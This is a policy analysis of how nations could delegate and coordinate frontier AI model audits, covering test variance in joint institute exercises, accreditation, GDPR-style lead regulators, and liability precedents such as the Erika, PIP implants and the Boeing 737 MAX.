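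Most of the changes mattered less than the institutes had expected, but the effect of temperature on Model E would be large enough to change a verdict. If a rule treated a model as dangerous when it solved half the puzzles, a model that scored 60% at the low temperature could score about 37% at the high one and pass. (The exercise's closing summary attributes the decline to Model F, but its detailed results attribute it to Model E.)

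The scoring rule also affects how capable a model appears. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others, so a laboratory that reports the average success rate will make the model look much less capable than one that counts every puzzle it solved at least once. The second number may be more relevant when a hacker can keep trying.

Faulty tests can also make a model look safer than it is. One puzzle's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The models could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, but Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the problems may have lowered the scores.

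The other part of the exercise tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models graded the results, and human reviewers checked them. One grader disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The human reviewers did not always agree with each other either, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The Canadian team reported an English pass rate of 57% for one model and the French team reported 60% for the same model, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable results differently.

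Model graders had done better in the second exercise, which tested simple conversations instead of agents. Their largest disagreement with human graders was 18.9%, for Japanese. The usual cause was an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the model grader accepted and the human did not.

These figures probably understate how much independent laboratories would disagree. Singapore ran the main tests in the second exercise and in the fraud and privacy part of the third, using one software platform and giving the other institutes a common grading guide. Australia and Japan ran some separate tests in the second exercise, and France and Korea tried variations in the third. But nobody has published a trial in which many institutes designed and ran their own tests of the same model for the same danger.

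*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of them. The same is true of Canada, so national wealth alone does not explain which institutes ran models. Central testing saves money and avoids accidental differences, but it spreads the lead institute's mistakes to everyone. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice that the automated graders performed poorly in Kiswahili, but had little control over them.

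### Protocols, comparison tests and peer evaluation

A shared protocol is the easiest way to reduce accidental differences. Judging by the joint exercises, it should cover the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools, the scoring rule and the treatment of borderline answers. It should not always prescribe identical settings. Model E did best at a temperature of about 0.85 to 1.0 and Model F at 0.55, so testing both at the same temperature would have underestimated at least one of them. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test. The protocol could standardise the search for the best setting and leave the setting itself open. The main drawback of a detailed protocol is that developers can train their models to pass it, so the central body should keep some tasks secret.

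Comparison tests show whether laboratories can follow the protocol. The central body sends each of them the same model and compares their results with a reference value, using

z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ expected spread.

Laboratories in other fields commonly treat a z-score beyond 2 in either direction as a warning and one beyond 3 as a failure. If the reference value is 40% of tasks solved and the expected spread is 4 percentage points, a laboratory that reports 27% has a z-score of −3.25 and needs to find out why. A laboratory usually knows when it is taking part in a comparison, so a good result is evidence of its competence but not of how carefully it works for paying clients. The reference value can also be wrong, especially if it is the average of results from laboratories that all make the same mistake.

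The accreditation bodies that approve laboratories also need to be checked, and at present they check one another. Experts from several accreditation bodies visit a candidate, read its files and watch its staff assess a real laboratory. If it passes, it can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Members normally re-evaluate one another at least every four years.

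Two global organisations used to run these arrangements: ILAC, mainly for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF, mainly for firms that issue certificates. They have merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which has a single arrangement covering both fields (IAF, 2026). SAC, Singapore's accreditation body, confirms that the new organisation began full operations on 1 January 2026 and that existing accreditations remain valid. UKAS, its British counterpart, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Regional groups of accreditation bodies do part of the evaluation, but must first pass an evaluation themselves, according to *International recognition*, a page from IAAC, the group for the Americas.

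An AI agreement could use this system instead of building its own, but it would inherit some weaknesses. Like auditors who check one another, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. A four-year cycle is far too slow for laboratories whose methods change every few months. Accreditation certifies that a laboratory is competent in a particular method, so it is of little use until laboratories agree on methods for testing frontier models.

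Governments do not have to accept a foreign test result just because the laboratory holds a recognised accreditation. *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024), a voluntary arrangement from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), aims to make governments more willing to accept such results for products that contain AI. An agency that adopts it signals that it will accept independent assessments based on the arrangement's principles. UNECE also warns that agencies within one country may test AI differently, for example in medical devices and in machinery, so a state may have to make its own regulators consistent before it can offer consistency to other states.

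### One lead regulator: the EU's experience with data protection

Protocols and peer evaluation do not help if a regulator has good evidence but is reluctant to act on it. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), addresses this through central review. Since 2018, a company that operates across the EU has dealt mainly with one *lead authority*, the regulator in the country where it has its main European establishment. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national regulators, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

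This gave Ireland's Data Protection Commission an unusually large role, because Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and other technology companies have their European headquarters there. Critics have long complained that the regulator is too slow and lenient. In May 2021 the European Parliament called on the European Commission to start infringement proceedings against Ireland. In its defence, the regulator took on some of the hardest cases in Europe, against companies that could afford to contest every step, and it has since imposed most of the largest GDPR fines. But other regulators had to force it to increase some of those fines.

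In December 2018, the Irish regulator began to investigate whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later it circulated a draft decision with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other regulators objected to parts of the draft. In July 2021 the board found additional violations and told Ireland to reassess the fine, taking account of the turnover of the whole Facebook group. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million. The board also halved the time WhatsApp had to comply, from six months to three. In 2023 the board ordered a fine in a case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, where the Irish draft had proposed none, and the resulting fine of €1.2 billion was a record at the time.

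Central review therefore corrected leniency, but it did much less to reduce delay. The WhatsApp case took 33 months, and for the first 24 the other regulators had no draft to object to. A lead authority that wanted to protect a company could take longer to write its draft.

The EU adopted a reform in November 2025 to deal with this. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. It will also have to send the other regulators an early summary of the main issues, so that they can disagree before the investigation ends. The privacy group noyb has argued that the new procedures are so complicated that they may slow cases down. Even if they work as intended, a complex case could take 27 months to reach a draft, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the AI model.

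An AI agreement could still use lead authorities, since a developer should not have to give its secrets to 30 regulators. But the lead would usually be the developer's home regulator, which has the strongest reason to delay. The agreement should therefore set deadlines in weeks and automatically transfer a case to the central body when the lead misses a deadline.

### Uniform rules or up-to-date tests

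Parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Tests also go out of date. If a test stays useful for six months and the central body needs 18 months to agree on a replacement, the member states would all be using the same obsolete test two-thirds of the time. If each state replaced its tests on its own schedule, the tests would be more current, but nobody could compare results across states.

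The central body can avoid part of this dilemma by fixing only what changes slowly, such as which dangers count, how laboratories report results and what goes in the register. The test tasks could change much faster. If Northland's institute discovered a new way to get dangerous help from a model, its regulator could start testing for it at once. Other states would have 60 days to adopt the new test or explain why not, and the test would expire after six months unless the central body renewed it. A national test could add to the common requirements but not replace them, so no state could attract developers by inventing an easier test.

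The GDPR has a similar emergency procedure, which lets a national regulator act alone on its own territory for up to three months. In July 2023 Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used it to ban Meta from showing certain personalised advertisements to Norwegian users. In October, at Norway's request, the board told Ireland to extend the ban to all the countries that apply the GDPR. One regulator's temporary measure became a common rule in a little over three months, far less time than an ordinary case takes.

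A state could abuse this freedom by designing a test that only foreign models fail. The central body should require the state to publish results for its own developers' models too, and to let another laboratory repeat the test. To keep old and new results comparable, the central body could store a few older models and run every new test on them. If a model that solved 40% of the old tasks solves only 25% of the new ones, the new test is harder for that model, and a new model that scores 25% may be as capable as one that scored 40% on the old test.

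## Who answers when an enforcer fails

Even if every auditor runs the same up-to-date tests, a dangerous model will sometimes pass. Someone then has to explain the mistake, someone has to judge it, and someone has to compensate the victims. Delegation complicates this because several organisations may have contributed to the failure.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability more narrowly than common usage, in which the word often means little more than good behaviour. An actor is accountable if it must explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and if the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court or a professional body, and it need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose bad administration and leave parliament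 to put pressure on the minister.

By this definition, publishing documents does not make anyone accountable, because nobody has to read them or act on them. In Northland, the duties would be roughly as follows.

| Actor | Must explain itself to | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Auditor, national authority and courts | Fines, a halted release, damages |
| Accredited auditor | National authority, central body's back-checkers and courts | Loss of accreditation, damages |
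| National authority | Northland's parliament and courts, and the central body | Dismissals at home, loss of recognition abroad |
| Central body | Member states | Budget cuts, new leaders |

The central body answers to the weakest forum, its member states. These include the governments whose regulators it oversees, and some of those governments may be happy with poor oversight. People in other countries who are harmed by a failure have no forum unless a court will hear them.

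### One failure, four mistakes

Suppose Northland's largest developer wants to release a new model. The test protocol requires ten attempts at each hacking task, but the accredited auditor saves money by making only one, and passes the model. The developer knows from its own tests that the model can break into hospital networks, but tells no one. Northland's regulator accepts the audit report without checking how many attempts the auditor made. The central body was due to back-check this auditor but has postponed the visit.

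Three months later, criminals use the model to shut down hospital computers in Westland. Two patients die and the hospitals lose $300 million. The developer can point to its certificate, the auditor to the results the developer withheld, the regulator to the auditor's report, and the central body to the regulator.

### The responsibility of states

The standard statement of the law on state responsibility is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The regulator is part of the Northland state, so its acts count as Northland's. A private company's acts also count when it is using governmental authority given to it by Northland's law, even if it breaks its instructions. An auditor whose certificate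 is itself the legal permission to release a model would probably meet this test. An auditor that only advises the regulator might not, but Northland would still answer for the regulator's decision to accept bad advice.

If Northland promised that no model above a danger threshold would reach the market, the release was a breach. If it promised only to take reasonable care, Westland has to show that Northland supervised its auditors badly. In 2011 an international tribunal considered a similar duty for states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. It advised that a state is not liable for damage caused by a company it sponsors if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures, and acknowledged that some victims might then get no compensation.

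Space law offers a stricter precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite pays for any damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. Under a similar rule for AI, Westland would not have to prove poor supervision, but states with frontier developers would probably resist such a rule.

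Westland would also need a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so an AI agreement would need its own compulsory arbitration.

### International organisations and their immunity

A second set of articles, from 2011, covers international organisations. Under these articles, an organisation is responsible for its agents, meaning people or companies it tasks with carrying out its functions. The central body might have to answer for the auditor's mistake if it had accredited the auditor itself and assigned it to the developer. But Northland's regulator accredited the auditor, so the central body would probably answer only for its own conduct, such as postponing the back-check.

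Responsibility may help victims little, however, because national courts usually cannot hear claims against an international organisation. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court confirmed that the UN was immune from their lawsuit. Later that year the UN apologised and announced a $400 million plan to help Haiti, but it raised only a small part of the money.

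The central body needs some immunity, or a state that disliked its findings could harass it in the state's own courts. It could keep that immunity and still accept claims before an independent tribunal. The tribunal would need a budget set aside in advance, because governments may not contribute after a disaster.

### Suing the auditor for negligence

The hospitals and the patients' relatives would therefore probably sue the auditor and the developer in a national court. In English law, they would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, that their relationship with the auditor was close enough, and that it would be fair to impose a duty of care. De Bruyne, in *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* (2019), describes how hard this has been for people who suffered losses because a ship was badly inspected.

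In the *Marc Rich* case, the House of Lords held that a classification society owed no duty to the owners of cargo that sank with a ship it had allowed to sail. The judges feared that a duty would lead to many more claims and add a layer of insurance. But in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal refused to apply the same reasoning to a private inspector who had approved a light aircraft that then crashed and injured a passenger. If courts followed these two cases, the relatives of the two patients would have a better claim than the hospitals, although the hospitals lost far more money.

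Dutch law poses another obstacle. In 2004 the country's highest court ruled on the *Linda*, a vessel that had passed inspection but capsized a year later because its hull was corroded, damaging a dredging installation. The court rejected the installation owner's claims against the inspectors and the government because the safety rules were meant to protect public safety, not the owner's finances. An AI agreement could avoid this result by requiring each member country to specify in its law that audits are meant to protect people and businesses both at home and abroad.

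The claimants must also show that the auditor's mistake caused the harm. In a civil case, a 60% chance that a full test would have stopped the release is normally enough, but a 40% chance is not. The auditor might also argue that the criminals would have used another model. A register of audits would help the court because it would show what the auditor tested and what comparable models could do at the time.

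### The Erika

The Maltese-flagged tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship for its owner and inspected it on Malta's behalf. According to ITIC, an insurer of transport professionals, the French courts' experts concluded that RINA should have detected the severe corrosion that led to the sinking.

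The courts found four parties guilty of pollution: the shipowner's representative, the head of the company that maintained the ship, RINA, and the oil company Total. The Cour de cassation (2012), France's highest court in such cases, upheld RINA's fine of €375,000. Damages came to €203.8 million, more than 500 times that fine, according to IOPC Funds (2019), which compensates victims of oil spills. Liability was joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any liable party. The appeal court had excused Total from paying damages, but the highest court reversed this because Total's own checks would have exposed the ship's weaknesses if done properly, according to the CML-CMI Database.

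Malta avoided prosecution. In an earlier ruling, the Cour de cassation (2004) held that Malta's maritime authority was immune because issuing a flag and certificates is a sovereign act. The court rejected the French state's argument that immunity should not cover the technical inspections, which Malta had delegated to a private company.

RINA might have escaped liability as well. The appeal court thought that a society acting for a flag state could share the state's immunity, but that RINA had given it up by taking part in the proceedings. The victims' success therefore depended partly on that decision by RINA's lawyers.

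### Can a deputy claim its government's immunity?

Courts have disagreed since at least 1993 about whether classification societies are immune from liability when they certify ships for a state. That year, an American appeals court protected a society over certificates it issued for the Bahamas. In 2012, a court in Genoa accepted the immunity of RINA, another classification society, in a case about a Panamanian ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people.

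The EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in another case about the same ferry. Its *Judgment in Case C-641/18* (2020) held that victims could sue in Italy, and that RINA could claim immunity only so far as its work expressed Panama's public powers. The shipowner had paid RINA under an ordinary commercial contract to check the ship against rules that Panama had chosen. Morath (2020), in *Third-party liability of classification and certification societies*, welcomes the result but doubts the court's claim that the inspector merely applies the law, because a ship cannot sail if the inspector refuses a certificate.

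The more power an agreement gives auditors to stop the release of an AI system, the stronger their argument that they are exercising public power and cannot be sued. The agreement should therefore require auditors to give up immunity for negligent work as a condition of accreditation.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold around a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010, many filled with silicone it had not declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. Notified bodies are private assessors, and the EU's AI Act uses them too. PIP hid the undeclared silicone from the auditors, and a French criminal court found that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the fraud.

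In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Taylor Wessing (2017), a law firm, warned that this might increase uncertainty because each country's courts would apply different rules.

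National courts reached different results. German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). French appeal courts contradicted one another, and in May 2023 the country's highest court overturned all or part of their rulings and sent the dispute to Lyon (TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023)). In January 2024, Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reported that a court had ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate 605 of 1,319 claimants. The court thought TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal.

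It is hard to blame an auditor for skipping a check that the rules did not require. The EU now requires notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. An AI agreement should likewise specify which records an auditor must compare. For example, if a developer has bought enough chips for ten large training runs but declared only three, the auditor should have to ask what the other chips were used for.

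### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA had approved the aircraft with a lot of help from Boeing employees, who had legal authority to check the company's compliance on the FAA's behalf. They were in a weaker position than the auditors in Gujarat because they worked for the company they were checking.

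A House of Representatives committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents with delegated authority reported undue pressure. The transport department's inspector general found that FAA engineers had not fully understood the software, partly because Boeing had presented it as a small change to an existing system.

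An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary was more favourable, finding in January 2020 that delegation was an effective tool and should continue. Both views can be right. The FAA could never employ enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, but it delegated work on this software without knowing enough to see how dangerous it was.

In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating but tightened the rules. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA approves the manufacturers' employees who act for it, assigns them advisers from its own staff, and can fine managers who interfere with those employees. It must also review the assumptions behind a critical design feature before delegating its approval. These changes have helped only partly. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganised system still left room for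 retaliation against the employees who act for the FAA.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Most of the money went to airlines as compensation, and $500 million went to the victims' families. Suing the FAA would have been much harder. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that victims of a fire on an older Boeing aircraft could not sue the government for certifying the plane, because the law protects an agency's choices about how much to inspect. If Northland's law had a similar rule, Westland's hospitals could not recover damages from the regulator that read the audit report too quickly.

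### Liability that auditors can afford

Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, though nobody knows how strong that reason is. De Bruyne cites a study finding that hospitals had more preventable accidents after American states capped damages for medical malpractice. Other research has found weaker effects.

Unlimited liability could drive good auditors out of a field that already has too few. If the Northland auditor is worth $3 million and has $20 million of insurance, it can pay less than 8% of the hospitals' losses before it goes bankrupt. If the developer is jointly liable, the hospitals can collect the rest from it. This also seems fair, because the developer knew about the danger.

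Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft federal bill in the United States would go to the other extreme, protecting licensed auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The auditor that made one attempt instead of ten might owe nothing unless a court found that it had cheated on purpose. Brundage and colleagues suggest narrower protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, designed to avoid a gap in liability.

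EU shipping law offers a possible compromise. If a court holds a flag state liable for an accident that its classification society caused, the state can recover money from the society. The state may cap the society's liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence or deliberate acts. The caps can be as low as €4 million for death or injury and €2 million for property, which would cover little of the damage from an oil spill like the Erika's in 1999. An AI agreement could set the cap at the amount of insurance that an auditor must carry.

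The oil industry also pays for a fund that compensates victims up to a limit without requiring them to prove negligence. AI developers could pay for a similar fund. If eight developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund would have $400 million after five years, enough to pay Westland's hospitals while the courts decided who should repay the fund.

### Appeals against wrongful sanctions

An enforcer can also fail by punishing someone who has done nothing wrong. In 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected terrorist financiers. European authorities froze his assets, as the UN required, without telling him the evidence against him, and the UN had no independent body to hear his appeal. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European measure against him. The Security Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review such cases, and it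 removed Kadi from the list in 2012. If a central body gave no reasons for its decisions, national courts would probably undermine them in the same way.

Anyone facing a sanction should know the accusation and the main evidence, have a chance to reply, and receive written reasons. Whoever hears the appeal should have had no part in the original decision. In anti-doping, for example, the losing side can appeal to a separate court. The rest of the procedure should depend on how much harm a delay would cause.

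| Sanction | Before it takes effect | Who hears the appeal | During the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state loses its certificate | Written findings and 60 days to respond | Independent panel of the central body | The state keeps its certificate, except in an emergency |
| An auditor loses its accreditation | Written findings and 14 days to respond | Panel outside the accrediting body | The auditor takes no new work |
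| A developer must halt a release | Short written reasons with the order | National court with technical advisers, within ten days | The release stays halted |

These periods are only suggestions. If a ten-day delay costs the developer $50 million and a dangerous release would cause $5 billion of harm, stopping the release before a full hearing is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%. Longer delays are harder to defend. At the same daily cost, a 100-day delay is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%.

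Developers should also be able to challenge an audit before it leads to a sanction. Brundage and colleagues would let them correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting a developer either fix a problem and have the auditor test again, or send a technical dispute to a panel that had no part in the audit. Any unresolved disagreement would stay in the record. This procedure is better than a private negotiation over the wording, in which a large developer could wear down a small auditor.

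### Publishing findings and keeping secrets

Westland's hospitals would want to read the audit before relying on the model or suing over it. But a full report could give competitors the developer's methods and show criminals how to get past the safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues propose tiered disclosure. The developer and the auditors' oversight body would see everything, and so would a regulator or court if the problem needed correcting. Arbitrators would see what concerned their dispute, and a business using the model what concerned its use. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous data on common failures. The public would get a statement of what the auditor examined, the result and its limitations.

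An international agreement would need another tier of access to audit reports for foreign governments. If the auditor had found that the model could attack hospital networks, Westland's regulator would need a warning in time to protect them, though not instructions for the attack. The central body could send such warnings, but its staff may come from rival states, so only a small group with security clearance should read the full reports.

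It also helps to distinguish trade secrets from security secrets. A training method may stay valuable for years, and the public rarely needs to know it. A way around a safeguard is dangerous mainly until the developer blocks it, so the auditor could publish it after a set period, as software security researchers often do after 90 days. If anyone can download the model, the developer may be unable to fix copies already in use, and the details may have to stay secret much longer.

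Developers will be tempted to call embarrassing findings secret. The public statement should therefore list how many findings the auditor withheld and on what grounds, and an independent reviewer should check those grounds. A victim who sues should be able to have a judge examine the full report in a closed hearing, because the withheld findings could include the evidence of negligence.

### Does delegation let governments shift blame?

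Governments have an obvious motive to delegate unpopular or risky work. The political scientist Christopher Hood describes delegation as a standard way for officials to avoid blame. Northland's minister could take credit for strict AI rules and, after the attack in Westland, announce that an independent auditor had made a mistake. The real cases partly support this suspicion, since Malta escaped prosecution for the Erika and American law largely protects the FAA from lawsuits.

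Supporters of delegation can reply that written duties make a failure easier to trace. If one ministry did everything, an outsider might never learn whether the tests, the supervision or the final decision had gone wrong. In the Erika case, the division of work let the courts identify what the owner, the manager, the classification society and the oil company had each done wrong. Congress could change particular parts of the FAA's system because investigators had shown where it failed.

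The reply is right about finding the cause but less convincing about who pays, because a victim can trace a failure to an organisation that is immune or bankrupt. An agreement could require Northland to compensate Westland for any failure by Northland's regulator or auditors, and then let Northland recover what it can from the auditor and the developer. Northland's government would then lose money whenever it chose a poor auditor, and would have less to gain from blaming the auditor.
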